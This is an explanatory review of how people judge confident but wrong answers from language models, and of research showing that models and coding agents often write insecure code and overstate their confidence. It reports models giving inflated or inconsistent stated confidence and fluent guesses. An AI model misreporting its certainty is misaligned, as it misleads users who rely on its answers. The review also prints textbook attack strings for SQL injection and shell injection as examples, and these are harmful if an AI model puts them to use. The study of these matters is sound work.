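# How people judge confident but wrong answers from language models, and why inexperienced programmers accept insecure advice

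## What it means to trust an answer the right amount

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large collections of text and write new text, including code, in reply to requests. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Their wrong answers read as smoothly as their right ones, so readers must decide what to believe and what to check. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and computer security study how well people make that decision. It is especially hard for programmers who ask for help with security, because insecure code usually runs without errors.

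Suppose a student building a small website asks a chatbot how to store users' passwords. The reply is fluent and free of hedging. It recommends MD5, an old function that turns any text into a 32-character string, and includes a few lines of code. The student pastes in the code and creates an account. The right password works and a wrong one produces an error message, so the student moves on to the next feature. But MD5 is a bad way to store passwords because anyone who steals the database can test guesses very quickly, and nothing on the student's screen hinted at this.

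### Trust and reliance

The student trusted the answer and also relied on it, which are different things. Trust is the belief that an answer, or the system that produced it, is reliable. Researchers usually measure it by asking people for a rating. Reliance is what a person does with the answer, such as copying, checking or rejecting it, and researchers measure it by observing that behavior.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, distinguished trust from reliance in a review of research on how people use autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. They defined trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They borrowed a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances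 allow. Trust therefore "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Reliance can also exceed trust, since people rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. A student with an hour left before a deadline may paste in code that he or she only half trusts.

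Some authors do not distinguish trust from reliance. Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, build on the same model but describe overtrust as excessive reliance, which is a behaviour rather than an attitude. A reader comparing two studies of "trust" therefore has to check what the researchers recorded.

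Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Lee and See called these misuse and disuse, terms they took from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), and gave examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

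Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Lee and See used the phrase in their subtitle but did not define it. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI advice, notes that Lee and See gave examples of inappropriate reliance and otherwise concentrated on trust. The definition above became common later. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives it but warns that the literature does not define the term well.

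In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) count reliance as appropriate only when people tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A person who rejects every answer never overrelies, but also gets no use out of the right ones. If an assistant is right nine times in ten, accepting everything it says will work well on average, but Raees and Papangelis do not count this as appropriate reliance because the person is only complying.

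Ibrahim and colleagues illustrate overreliance with a programmer who accepts generated code that contains security vulnerabilities, even when they know enough to act differently. The student with the MD5 code probably lacks that knowledge. Accepting the answer is still overreliance in the behavioural sense, which applies whether or not the person could have known better. Whether an answer is right also depends on the standard used to judge it. The MD5 code is a right answer to "how do I make logins work?" but a wrong answer to "how do I store passwords safely?"

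### Calibration and discrimination

To accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones, a person needs some sense of which are which. Researchers often measure this by asking people to rate how likely an answer is to be correct, from 0 to 100%. Two properties of these ratings matter. Calibration is how closely they match the actual share of right answers, so about 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated reader rates at 80% are right. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Lee and See earlier described similar properties of trust in machines. They used "calibration" for how well trust corresponds to a machine's capabilities, and "resolution" for how finely it separates different levels of capability.

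The same two measures apply to a model. A model internally assigns probabilities to possible answers, but users normally see only its text. Stated confidence is the certainty that the text expresses, in words ("I am fairly sure") or as a number. It may not match the internal probability.

The common measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, give it as

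$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts the N answers into M bins of equal width by confidence, such as 70–80%, 80–90% and 90–100%. Within bin B_m, conf is the average confidence and acc is the share of answers that are right. The researcher takes the absolute difference between the two, weights it by the bin's share of all answers, and adds up the results. An ECE of zero means that average confidence equals accuracy in every bin. Because the differences are absolute, ECE alone doesn't show whether a person is overconfident or underconfident, so researchers also look at the direction of the gaps. People tend to overestimate how accurate language models are.

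The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. If a reader accepts every answer above some confidence cutoff, lowering the cutoff lets through more right answers but also more wrong ones. The ROC curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the cutoff moves down. The area under it is the chance that the reader had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means that every right answer ranked above every wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the reader tended to have more confidence in the wrong answers. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print gives ties no credit, but the following example uses the standard convention of counting a tie as half.

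Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers, of which seven are right. The first reader is 70% sure of every one. All ten fall into a single bin where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so ECE is zero and calibration is perfect. But all 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer (7 × 3) are tied in confidence, so AUC is 0.5. This reader knows that about three answers are wrong but can't tell which.

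The second reader is certain of six answers, 85% sure of two and 75% sure of two:

| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Share right | Gap | Weight | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.6 | 0.00 |
| 85% | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| 75% | 0 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.22. Average confidence is 92% but accuracy is only 70%, so this reader is overconfident. The ranking is nearly perfect, though. The six right answers at 100% rank above all three wrong ones, which gives 18 correctly ordered pairs. The right answer at 85% ranks above two wrong ones and ties with the third, which adds 2.5 because a tie counts as half. The total is 20.5 out of 21, or an AUC of about 0.98.

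Which reader is better off depends on what they do next. If each has time to check four answers, the second reader checks the four that felt least certain and catches all three errors. The first has no reason to prefer any four, and would catch 1.2 errors on average by picking at random. But if both readers use anything they are at least 70% sure of without checking, both accept all three wrong answers, and the second reader's good ranking doesn't help. Discrimination helps only if the reader sets a sensible cutoff, and calibration helps them set it.

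### Why working code is no evidence of security

In most programming, a person who trusts a bad answer soon finds out, because the program crashes or prints the wrong total. Running the code tests its functional correctness, which means whether it does the task it was written for.

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and it often has no effect on normal use. In *Testing for Software Security*, Thompson and Whittaker (2002) explained that an ordinary bug stops software from doing something it should, while software with a security bug typically does what it should and something extra as well. Their example is a media player that plays every file flawlessly but also writes the contents to unencrypted temporary storage, where a pirate can copy them. Testers overlook the side effect because they are looking for missing or incorrect output.

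The student's login page passes every test the student thinks of, and it would pass the same tests if it stored passwords safely. A test that secure and insecure code pass equally often cannot show which kind a programmer has, but it can still mislead. Each successful run is a good reason to believe that the code works, and a person who does not separate function from security will become more confident in the code overall. Confidence then rises for secure and insecure answers alike, which does not improve discrimination between them. Corrective feedback comes only if someone attacks the site, perhaps years later, and even then the owner may not notice.

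Four flaws recur in the research on AI assistants and security.

The first is SQL injection. Programs use the language SQL to send queries to most databases, and a program is open to injection when it pastes a visitor's text straight into a query. *CWE-89*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a search meant to show users only their own items. If someone types `name' OR 'a'='a`, the condition becomes true for every row and the search returns everybody's items. The standard remedy is a parameterized query, which keeps the visitor's text separate from the instructions.

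The student's mistake is weak password hashing. A careful site stores only a hash of each password, the output of a one-way function, and compares hashes at login. MD5 is fast to compute, so a thief who steals the hashes can test guesses quickly. Without a salt, a random string that the site adds to each password before hashing, the thief can also hash a list of common passwords once and look for matches across the whole database. Okta's *hashing techniques for password storage* (2019) names Last.fm and Lifeboat as services that used unsalted MD5. Adding a salt does not make MD5 safe, because each guess is still fast. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the American standards agency, require a salt and a hashing scheme with an adjustable setting that makes every guess take substantial computing resources. Bcrypt and Argon2 are such schemes.

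Using AES in ECB mode is a misuse of a good cipher. AES encrypts data in 16-byte blocks, and ECB, the simplest way of applying it to a longer message, encrypts each block independently. Equal blocks of the original therefore become equal blocks of ciphertext, and an observer can see the repetition without the key. NIST's *Announcement of Proposal to Revise Special Publication 800-38A*, released in 2022, describes using ECB for confidential information as a severe vulnerability, and NIST has since decided to approve ECB only for specific listed purposes.

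The last flaw is passing untrusted text to a system shell, the program that carries out typed commands. In one example from MITRE's *CWE-78*, a program adds a user name to a command that lists that user's folder. If someone enters `;rm -rf /` as the name, the semicolon ends the first command and the rest runs as a second command that deletes the entire file system. Programmers can avoid this by using a library function instead of the shell, or a call that takes each argument separately.

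All four pass a casual test. The search finds the item, the login succeeds, the encrypted file decrypts to the original, and the folder listing appears. Ordinary use occasionally exposes a flaw. For example, the apostrophe in a customer's name, such as O'Reilly, can break the vulnerable SQL query. Even then, the programmer sees a bug with one surname rather than a security flaw.

### Two kinds of novice

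"Novice" can mean someone new to programming or someone new to security. A programming novice may be unable to follow what code does and so relies on running it. A security novice may have written software for years and read code fluently, but never learned how attackers think or why MD5 is a poor choice. The student may well be both, while a professional who has only built internal reporting tools may be new only to security.

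Security novices and programming novices are likely to go wrong differently. An experienced programmer who is new to security can judge whether generated code is well built, and may come to trust an assistant for good reasons. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how far a person's trust distinguishes between a system's functions. A security novice whose trust has low functional specificity extends justified confidence in the assistant's loops and file handling to its cryptography, which he or she cannot check. A programming novice has less justified confidence to extend, but is also less able to catch errors of any kind. Results from first-year students therefore do not necessarily apply to working developers, or the reverse. Studies outside programming use the word "novice" even more loosely. Raees and Papangelis classed the participants as novices in 20 of the 22 experiments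 they reviewed, across fields that included education, business and leisure.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Tests of models alone measure how often answers are wrong or insecure, and whether the models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. They involve no readers, so they can't measure how many people believe the bad answers. Experiments that ask people to rate answers provide some of this information. Because the researchers know which answers are right, they can calculate the calibration and discrimination of the ratings exactly. But the ratings measure only trust, and a participant who reports 60% confidence in an answer may or may not go on to use it.

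Programming experiments measure reliance through its results. Researchers give people a task with or without an assistant and inspect the finished code for vulnerabilities. If they assign the assistant at random, they can attribute a difference between the groups to it. But the finished code does not show why a person kept a flawed line. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) criticizes outcome measures in general because they cannot separate reasoned reliance from blind compliance.

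Some researchers deliberately have the assistant give a wrong or insecure answer and record who accepts it. This measures overreliance directly, but if every answer in the study is wrong, a participant who distrusts everything gets a perfect score and the study can't detect underreliance. Agreement with the assistant is also a poor measure on its own, since a person may have already held the same view. Many experiments therefore have participants answer before and after seeing the advice, so that researchers can tell who changed an answer because of it. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of their 22 studies. It fits multiple-choice questions better than programming, where people often ask for code before they have written any.

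Interviews and surveys capture habits and reasons that no laboratory task reproduces, but they depend on people's memory and self-knowledge. The student, for example, would truthfully report having tested the code. Records of real use show what people asked and sometimes what they copied, but usually nobody has marked the answers as right or wrong, so researchers can't tell whether the copying was appropriate or excessive.

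Trials of design changes compare an ordinary interface with one that adds, for example, a warning or a statement of uncertainty. The acceptance rate for right answers matters as much in these trials as the rate for wrong ones. Suppose a warning cuts acceptance of insecure code from 60% to 40% and acceptance of secure code from 90% to 70%. Overreliance falls by 20 percentage points, but underreliance rises by the same amount, and researchers who tested only insecure code would see only the improvement.

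## Tests of the models alone: confidence, accuracy and security advice

Because of how developers train and grade language models, their wrong answers are rarely hesitant or garbled, which makes errors harder for readers to reject. Researchers have tested models without human readers, measuring how well the models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, how often they warn about insecure code and how often they write it.

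### Why wrong answers come out fluent

Developers first train a language model on a large collection of text so that it gives high probability to similar text. Spelling, grammar and tone follow patterns that recur in millions of sentences, so the model learns them almost perfectly, but many facts follow no pattern. From thousands of examples of "was born on", the model learns that a date comes next. Those examples don't help it with the birthday of someone the collection barely mentions, so it writes a well-formed sentence with the wrong date.

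In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. Someone who asked once would have seen a single date and no sign that it was a guess.

They also proved that errors like this follow from the training itself, even if the training text contains none. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then use the trained model as a classifier, which accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. Test the classifier on an equal mix of valid texts and randomly drawn errors. If it accepts an error, the model gives that error a relatively high probability and will sometimes write it. If it rejects a valid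 text, the model gives that text very little probability. The probability missing from such texts must go somewhere, and when valid texts are few compared with errors, most of it goes to errors. Adding up both kinds of mistake gives

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv (for "Is It Valid") is the classifier's error rate. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model's own output and the training text land above the cutoff. This gap is a weak form of miscalibration. Ordinary training keeps it small, because a model with a large gap could improve its training score by scaling the probabilities above the cutoff up or down. So when the last two terms are small, a model that can't separate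 true statements of some kind from false ones will write false ones at a rate of at least about twice the classifier's error rate. For facts without a pattern, the theory gives a rough minimum. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The proof does not mean that errors are inevitable in a finished product. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never be wrong, and developers could train a model to give that reply when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Of ten popular benchmarks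 they checked, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave partial credit.

The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. If a model is 80% sure of its answer, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so abstaining, which scores 0, is better. This part of the paper is an argument about incentives and reports no experiment.

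One of the nine benchmarks, SWE-bench, counts a software patch as correct if it passes the project's unit tests. This scoring rewards functional correctness but gives no credit for security unless one of the tests checks for it.

Developers also train models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) summarizes a 2025 finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models often favor high-confidence answers regardless of correctness. This training can also make the remaining errors harder for evaluators to notice, because the model isn't penalized for errors they miss.

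This explanation fits an invented birthday better than it fits the MD5 code from the previous section. A person's birthday is hard for a model because it rarely appears in the training text. Insecure ways of storing passwords are common in old tutorials and forum answers, and the code runs. A model that suggests MD5 is probably imitating this frequent pattern rather than guessing at a rare fact. If so, teaching models to admit uncertainty would reduce insecure code less than it would reduce invented facts.

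### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

A language model assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can treat the probability of "B" as the model's internal confidence in that option. OpenAI's measurements, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy well on such questions after the first stage of training, but less well after reinforcement learning, a later stage that uses rewards.

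A model's stated confidence is generated text, so a reply of "90%" need not equal the model's internal probability. The internal probability can also mislead, because many models reason in writing before they answer. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token C becomes almost certain, even if the reasoning was weak.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) and based their main results on stated confidence. They tested eleven models, none newer than mid-2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Llama 3.1. Four of the six question sets covered true-or-false trivia, school science, logic problems from the American law school admission test and reading comprehension. In a fifth, the models judged answers supplied to them, about half of which were deliberately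 false. For multiple-choice questions, the models gave a probability for every option.

The models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%, but the results differed widely between the sets. On science and reading, where the models did well, most were underconfident. They were overconfident on the logic problems, where they got only 58.6% right, and when judging the ready-made answers.

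The sixth set, LifeEval, varied difficulty while keeping the task the same. A model learned a person's sex and the age that he or she had already reached, guessed the age at death, and stated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues computed the real chance from American life tables:

| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Actual chance of being right |
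|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models' confidence fell on harder questions, but by less than their accuracy did. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. This is a problem for anyone who uses a model's stated confidence to decide what to check, because that confidence is most inflated on hard questions, where checking matters most.

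Models that reason before answering did much better on LifeEval than ordinary chat models, with an average expected calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150. They also distinguished better between easy and hard cases. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, did worst, claiming 80% confidence on average when its guesses had a 53% chance of being right. None of the six sets contained code or security questions, so it is unknown how well these results carry over to a question about password storage.

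Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues looked for the cause of the overconfidence by comparing the base version of six models, which has only learned to predict text, with the version tuned for conversation. They used two models each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error by 13.1 points. Presenting the question in chat format added another 2.7 points to the calibration error.

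They then paired each question with one of its four possible answers and asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct. The two versions of each prompt differed in substance only in whether the answer appeared as the model's own reply or in the user's message. When it appeared as the model's own, average confidence was 18 percentage points higher on a scale from 0 to 100%, and 27 points higher when the models chose from seven phrases running from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the one commercial model in the study, the gaps were 11 and 22 points. On grade-school arithmetic, the effect almost disappeared for the larger Qwen and Gemma models when they stated their confidence, either as a number or as a phrase.

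These models' confidences were also inconsistent. Only one of four options can be right, so the confidences in all four should add up to 100%. When the answers appeared as the model's own, the average total was between roughly 200% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. A user who replies "are you sure?" is asking about the model's own answer, which is the condition that inflates confidence most. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the answer as the user's text instead, which lowered the totals and improved calibration. This may not help much in finding errors, though, because confidence in right and wrong answers overlapped heavily either way.

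### Whether models warn about insecure code

In ordinary use, few people ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. A programmer who pastes in code and asks for a bug fix may learn of a security flaw in it only if the model warns them unprompted. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give such warnings.

Researchers collected 300 Python and JavaScript questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Each question contained code flagged by CodeQL, a program that scans for known vulnerable patterns, and none mentioned security. For half of the questions, a commenter on the site had pointed out a security problem. Nobody had done so for the other half, and the researchers renamed variables and rearranged the code in those questions so that the models would be less likely to recognize it from training. They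 gave every question to GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus, and read all 900 replies.

| Model | Warned when a commenter had raised security | Warned when nobody had, code altered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60 of 150 (40%) | 25 of 150 (17%) |
| Llama 3 | 42 of 150 (28%) | 19 of 150 (13%) |
| Claude 3 | 33 of 150 (22%) | 18 of 150 (12%) |

Sajadi and colleagues suggest that the models did better on the first half because they had seen the comments in training. That is plausible, but the second half also contained a wider variety of flaws, and people may not have commented on these flaws because they were harder to see.

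In one question, a programmer asked why stray characters appeared at the end of web addresses saved to a file. The code also contained `verify=False`, which turns off the check of a website's identity and lets an attacker intercept the traffic. All three models fixed the stray characters, but none mentioned the disabled check. Like the student with the MD5 login, this programmer would have got a correct answer to their question.

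The models did best at spotting exposed secrets. They warned about 31% of cases where a program wrote sensitive information to a log file and 30% of cases with a password or key written into the code. They caught 24% of cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. They never or almost never mentioned path traversal, where a crafted file name gives access to files outside the intended folder. When the models warned about a flaw, they usually explained its cause, and did so more often than the human commenters.

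The researchers then chose 50 questions on which no model had warned and added the words "Address security vulnerabilities" to each. GPT-4 warned on 19 of the 25 from the first half and 6 of the 25 from the second. When the prompt also included CodeQL's description of the flaw, GPT-4 addressed the flaw in 24 and 20 of them, respectively. In 4 of those 50 replies, however, it dealt with the security problem and ignored the programmer's question. With the scanner, the user also doesn't need to know that there is a security problem to ask about.

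Every question in the study contained a flaw, so a model that attached a warning to everything would have scored 100%. The study measured how often these models missed a problem, but not how often they raised false alarms, which could lead users to skip the warnings.

Two other tests concern advice that is itself wrong. In 2023 Chen, Arunasalam and Celik tested ChatGPT and Google's Bard on more than a hundred common misconceptions about security and privacy. On average the two models wrongly supported 21.3% of them, and the error rate rose to 32.6% when the researchers repeated or rephrased the questions. Both models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the increase shows that a model could answer correctly once and still be wrong when asked again.

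In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues measured how often language models recommend software packages that don't exist. A package is a ready-made piece of software that programmers install by name from a public registry. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked whether the packages existed. At least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not, compared with 21.7% for openly available models. Programmers normally notice the error because the installation fails. But an attacker can register the invented name and put malicious code behind it, and then the installation succeeds. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented package, 43% of the invented names came back in all ten repetitions, so an attacker can find names that models are likely to recommend again.

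### How often current models write insecure code

Programmers increasingly hand whole tasks to coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading a project's files, editing them and running the result. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of 150 real vulnerabilities, the researchers removed the flawed code from the project in three ways: just the function, the whole file, or a large part of the program. The agent had to write the missing code from a specification that described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether a known attack on it succeeded. One project had a component that built and ran a system command, and the original programmer had left it open to the shell injection described in the previous section.

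The agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, and code that was both working and secure in 16.4% to 25.1%. Fable 5 had the highest share of working and secure code, at 25.1%, but even it left the known vulnerability in about two-thirds or more of its working solutions. The agents wrote more broken programs on larger tasks, but not more insecure ones.

Every task covers code where a human programmer once made a security mistake, and for most of the projects the researchers deliberately picked the hardest cases, so these numbers don't measure the share of all AI-written code that is insecure. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose model Qwen3.8-Max was one of the six evaluated and also helped write the tests and specifications. It ranked in the middle, so there is little reason to suspect that the test favored it.

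Asking for secure code can make a large difference when the task is small. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), commercial frontier models wrote safe code only 21.8% of the time on one set of prompts. Explicitly asking for secure code raised this to 84.3%, and naming the specific weakness to avoid raised it to 95.4%, so the models evidently could write safe code but mostly did not unless asked.

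Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result in *SecureForge*, which tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other models. They asked for secure, production-quality Python and told the models which weaknesses to avoid, but 23% of the programs still contained a vulnerability that a scanner could detect. About 13% of all the programs were vulnerable and also passed their functional tests. The researchers had built the prompts by searching for harmless-looking requests that led models to write vulnerable code, so the 23% applies to difficult requests, not typical ones.

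Security instructions have helped much less in large projects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, asked agents to add 186 features to real Python projects averaging more than 200,000 lines of code. All agents received a general reminder to consider security. The best performer, Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote code that worked for 57% of the tasks, but code that both worked and was secure for only 11.8%. When the researchers named the exact type of flaw to avoid, the share that was also secure rose to 15.1%, while the share that worked fell to 55.4%. *SecureVibeBench* (2026) found a similarly low rate on 105 tasks in C and C++, where the best agent produced working and secure code 23.8% of the time.

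A feature in the web framework Django shows why a hint may not be enough. The agent had to write a function that checks a password against its stored hash. Its function worked but returned immediately if the account had no usable password. The secure version does some otherwise pointless computing in that case, so that every reply takes about the same time. Without it, an attacker can measure the delay and work out which user names exist. A programmer or a model can know that timing leaks are dangerous without recognising that this line causes one. A short program has few places to look for such a leak. The age of the models may also explain part of the gap between the small and large tasks, since Zhao and colleagues tested models from 2025.

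Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested newer agents and found that they also copy vulnerabilities from the existing code in large projects. The researchers gave agents identical tasks in two versions of a project, one with secure code elsewhere and one with insecure code. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4% lower in the insecure version. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were among the models affected. Telling the agents to be careful about security reduced the copying but did not stop it.

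When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked why they had written it that way, they pointed to similar code in the project in 76.5% of cases. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it wrote the code, but the comparison between project versions independently supports this explanation, and both fit the idea that insecure code often comes from imitation. The review result suggests that asking agents to check their code afterwards is worthwhile. However, the researchers asked only about code they knew to be vulnerable, so the result does not show how often an agent would report flaws in sound code.

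The danger for a beginner's website is probably smaller. In 96 web application tasks, insecure neighboring applications lowered the share of working and secure solutions by only 3.4% compared with no neighbors.

### What has improved since the models in most user studies

Most studies of programmers used assistants from the GPT-4 generation or earlier, which differ in several ways from those people use now. Agents can now complete most tasks in test suites that require hundreds or thousands of lines of new code. Reasoning models state their confidence more accurately, at least on LifeEval. Current models can often write secure code when asked to, and Sun and colleagues cite earlier benchmarks in which newer generations of models produced fewer vulnerabilities.

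There is less evidence that models have improved at writing secure code when users don't ask for it. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) tested seven older assistants, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, on 81 Python prompts and found at least 73% of the programs vulnerable. The frontier models did no better in their own test, where they wrote safe code 21.8% of the time without a security request. The two tests used different prompts and grading methods, so comparing them doesn't measure change, but the results don't suggest a large improvement.

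Zhao and colleagues ran two generations of Google's Gemini on the same tasks. In one agent framework, Gemini 3 Pro produced working code 37.1% of the time, against 18.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To compare security separately, they looked only at tasks that all the models had solved. Averaged over three frameworks, 21.4% of the newer model's solutions to these tasks were secure, against 30.4% of the older model's. This is only one pair of models, both from 2025, and in the first framework the newer one did better on security too. Still, user studies with older assistants probably overstate how much broken code programmers encounter today, though there is less reason to think they overstate how often working code is insecure.

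## Experiments on how readers judge confident answers

Researchers have tested how well people can judge a model's answer from its text alone, how seeing an answer changes people's confidence in themselves, and who checks the answer. The four main experiments used quiz questions and everyday tasks, and none involved code.

### What readers can tell from an explanation

Steyvers and colleagues published their study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. In the first experiment, 122 of them each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Two groups judged answers by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 to multiple-choice questions from MMLU. A third group judged GPT-4o's short answers to trivia questions.

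The researchers compared these ratings with the model's internal confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true".

| Model | Calibration error (ECE), internal confidence | Calibration error (ECE), readers | AUC, internal confidence | AUC, readers |
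|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in calibration error the calibration gap, and the difference in AUC the discrimination gap. In a 2025 UC Irvine announcement, Steyvers described "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know." Readers' AUC was about 0.6, only a little above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

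The calibration gap depends heavily on the choice of questions. The researchers spread their questions roughly evenly over high and low levels of internal confidence, which made the set harder than usual. GPT-4o correctly answered 63% of the questions in the experiment, compared with 85% of a larger sample of 5,000 trivia questions. A reader who was 80% sure of every answer would look overconfident on the experimental set and slightly underconfident on the larger one, so the experiment is a poor guide to how overconfident readers are in everyday use. Discrimination depends less on average difficulty, and the discrimination gap was similar for all three models, at 0.14 to 0.19.

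People who thought they knew a subject well were not clearly better at spotting errors in it. For GPT-3.5, participants who expected to get more than half of a topic's questions right had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the rest, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Longer explanations and hedged wording

In the second experiment, the remaining 179 participants saw explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of certainty with three lengths. The researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest style contained only the answer and the statement of certainty, in about nine words. The researchers assigned the styles regardless of how confident the model really was.

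Readers responded strongly to stated certainty. They also had more confidence in longer explanations, although length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the statistical analysis favored no difference between the two.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They set two cutoffs to decide which wording fit. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" fit a confidence of up to 0.65, "sure" fit a confidence above 0.75, and "somewhat sure" fit anything in between. They kept only the ratings of answers whose wording followed this rule. Readers' AUC rose to 0.69 for GPT-3.5, 0.65 for PaLM 2 and 0.69 for GPT-4o, and their calibration error fell to 0.150, 0.225 and 0.111, respectively.

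This trial of matched wording was a simulation, and nobody used a chatbot that worked this way. The researchers also chose the cutoffs that gave the best results on the same data. When they averaged over all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, AUC was 0.649 and calibration error was 0.203, a smaller but still clear improvement. On the other hand, the hedges participants saw didn't mean anything, so participants had no reason to learn to rely on them. People who used a matched system for weeks might learn to rely on its wording more.

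The method needs access to the model's internal probabilities. A company that runs a model could build it in, but someone using an ordinary chatbot can't apply it. Asking the chatbot how sure it is would produce stated confidence, which has the problems described in the previous section.

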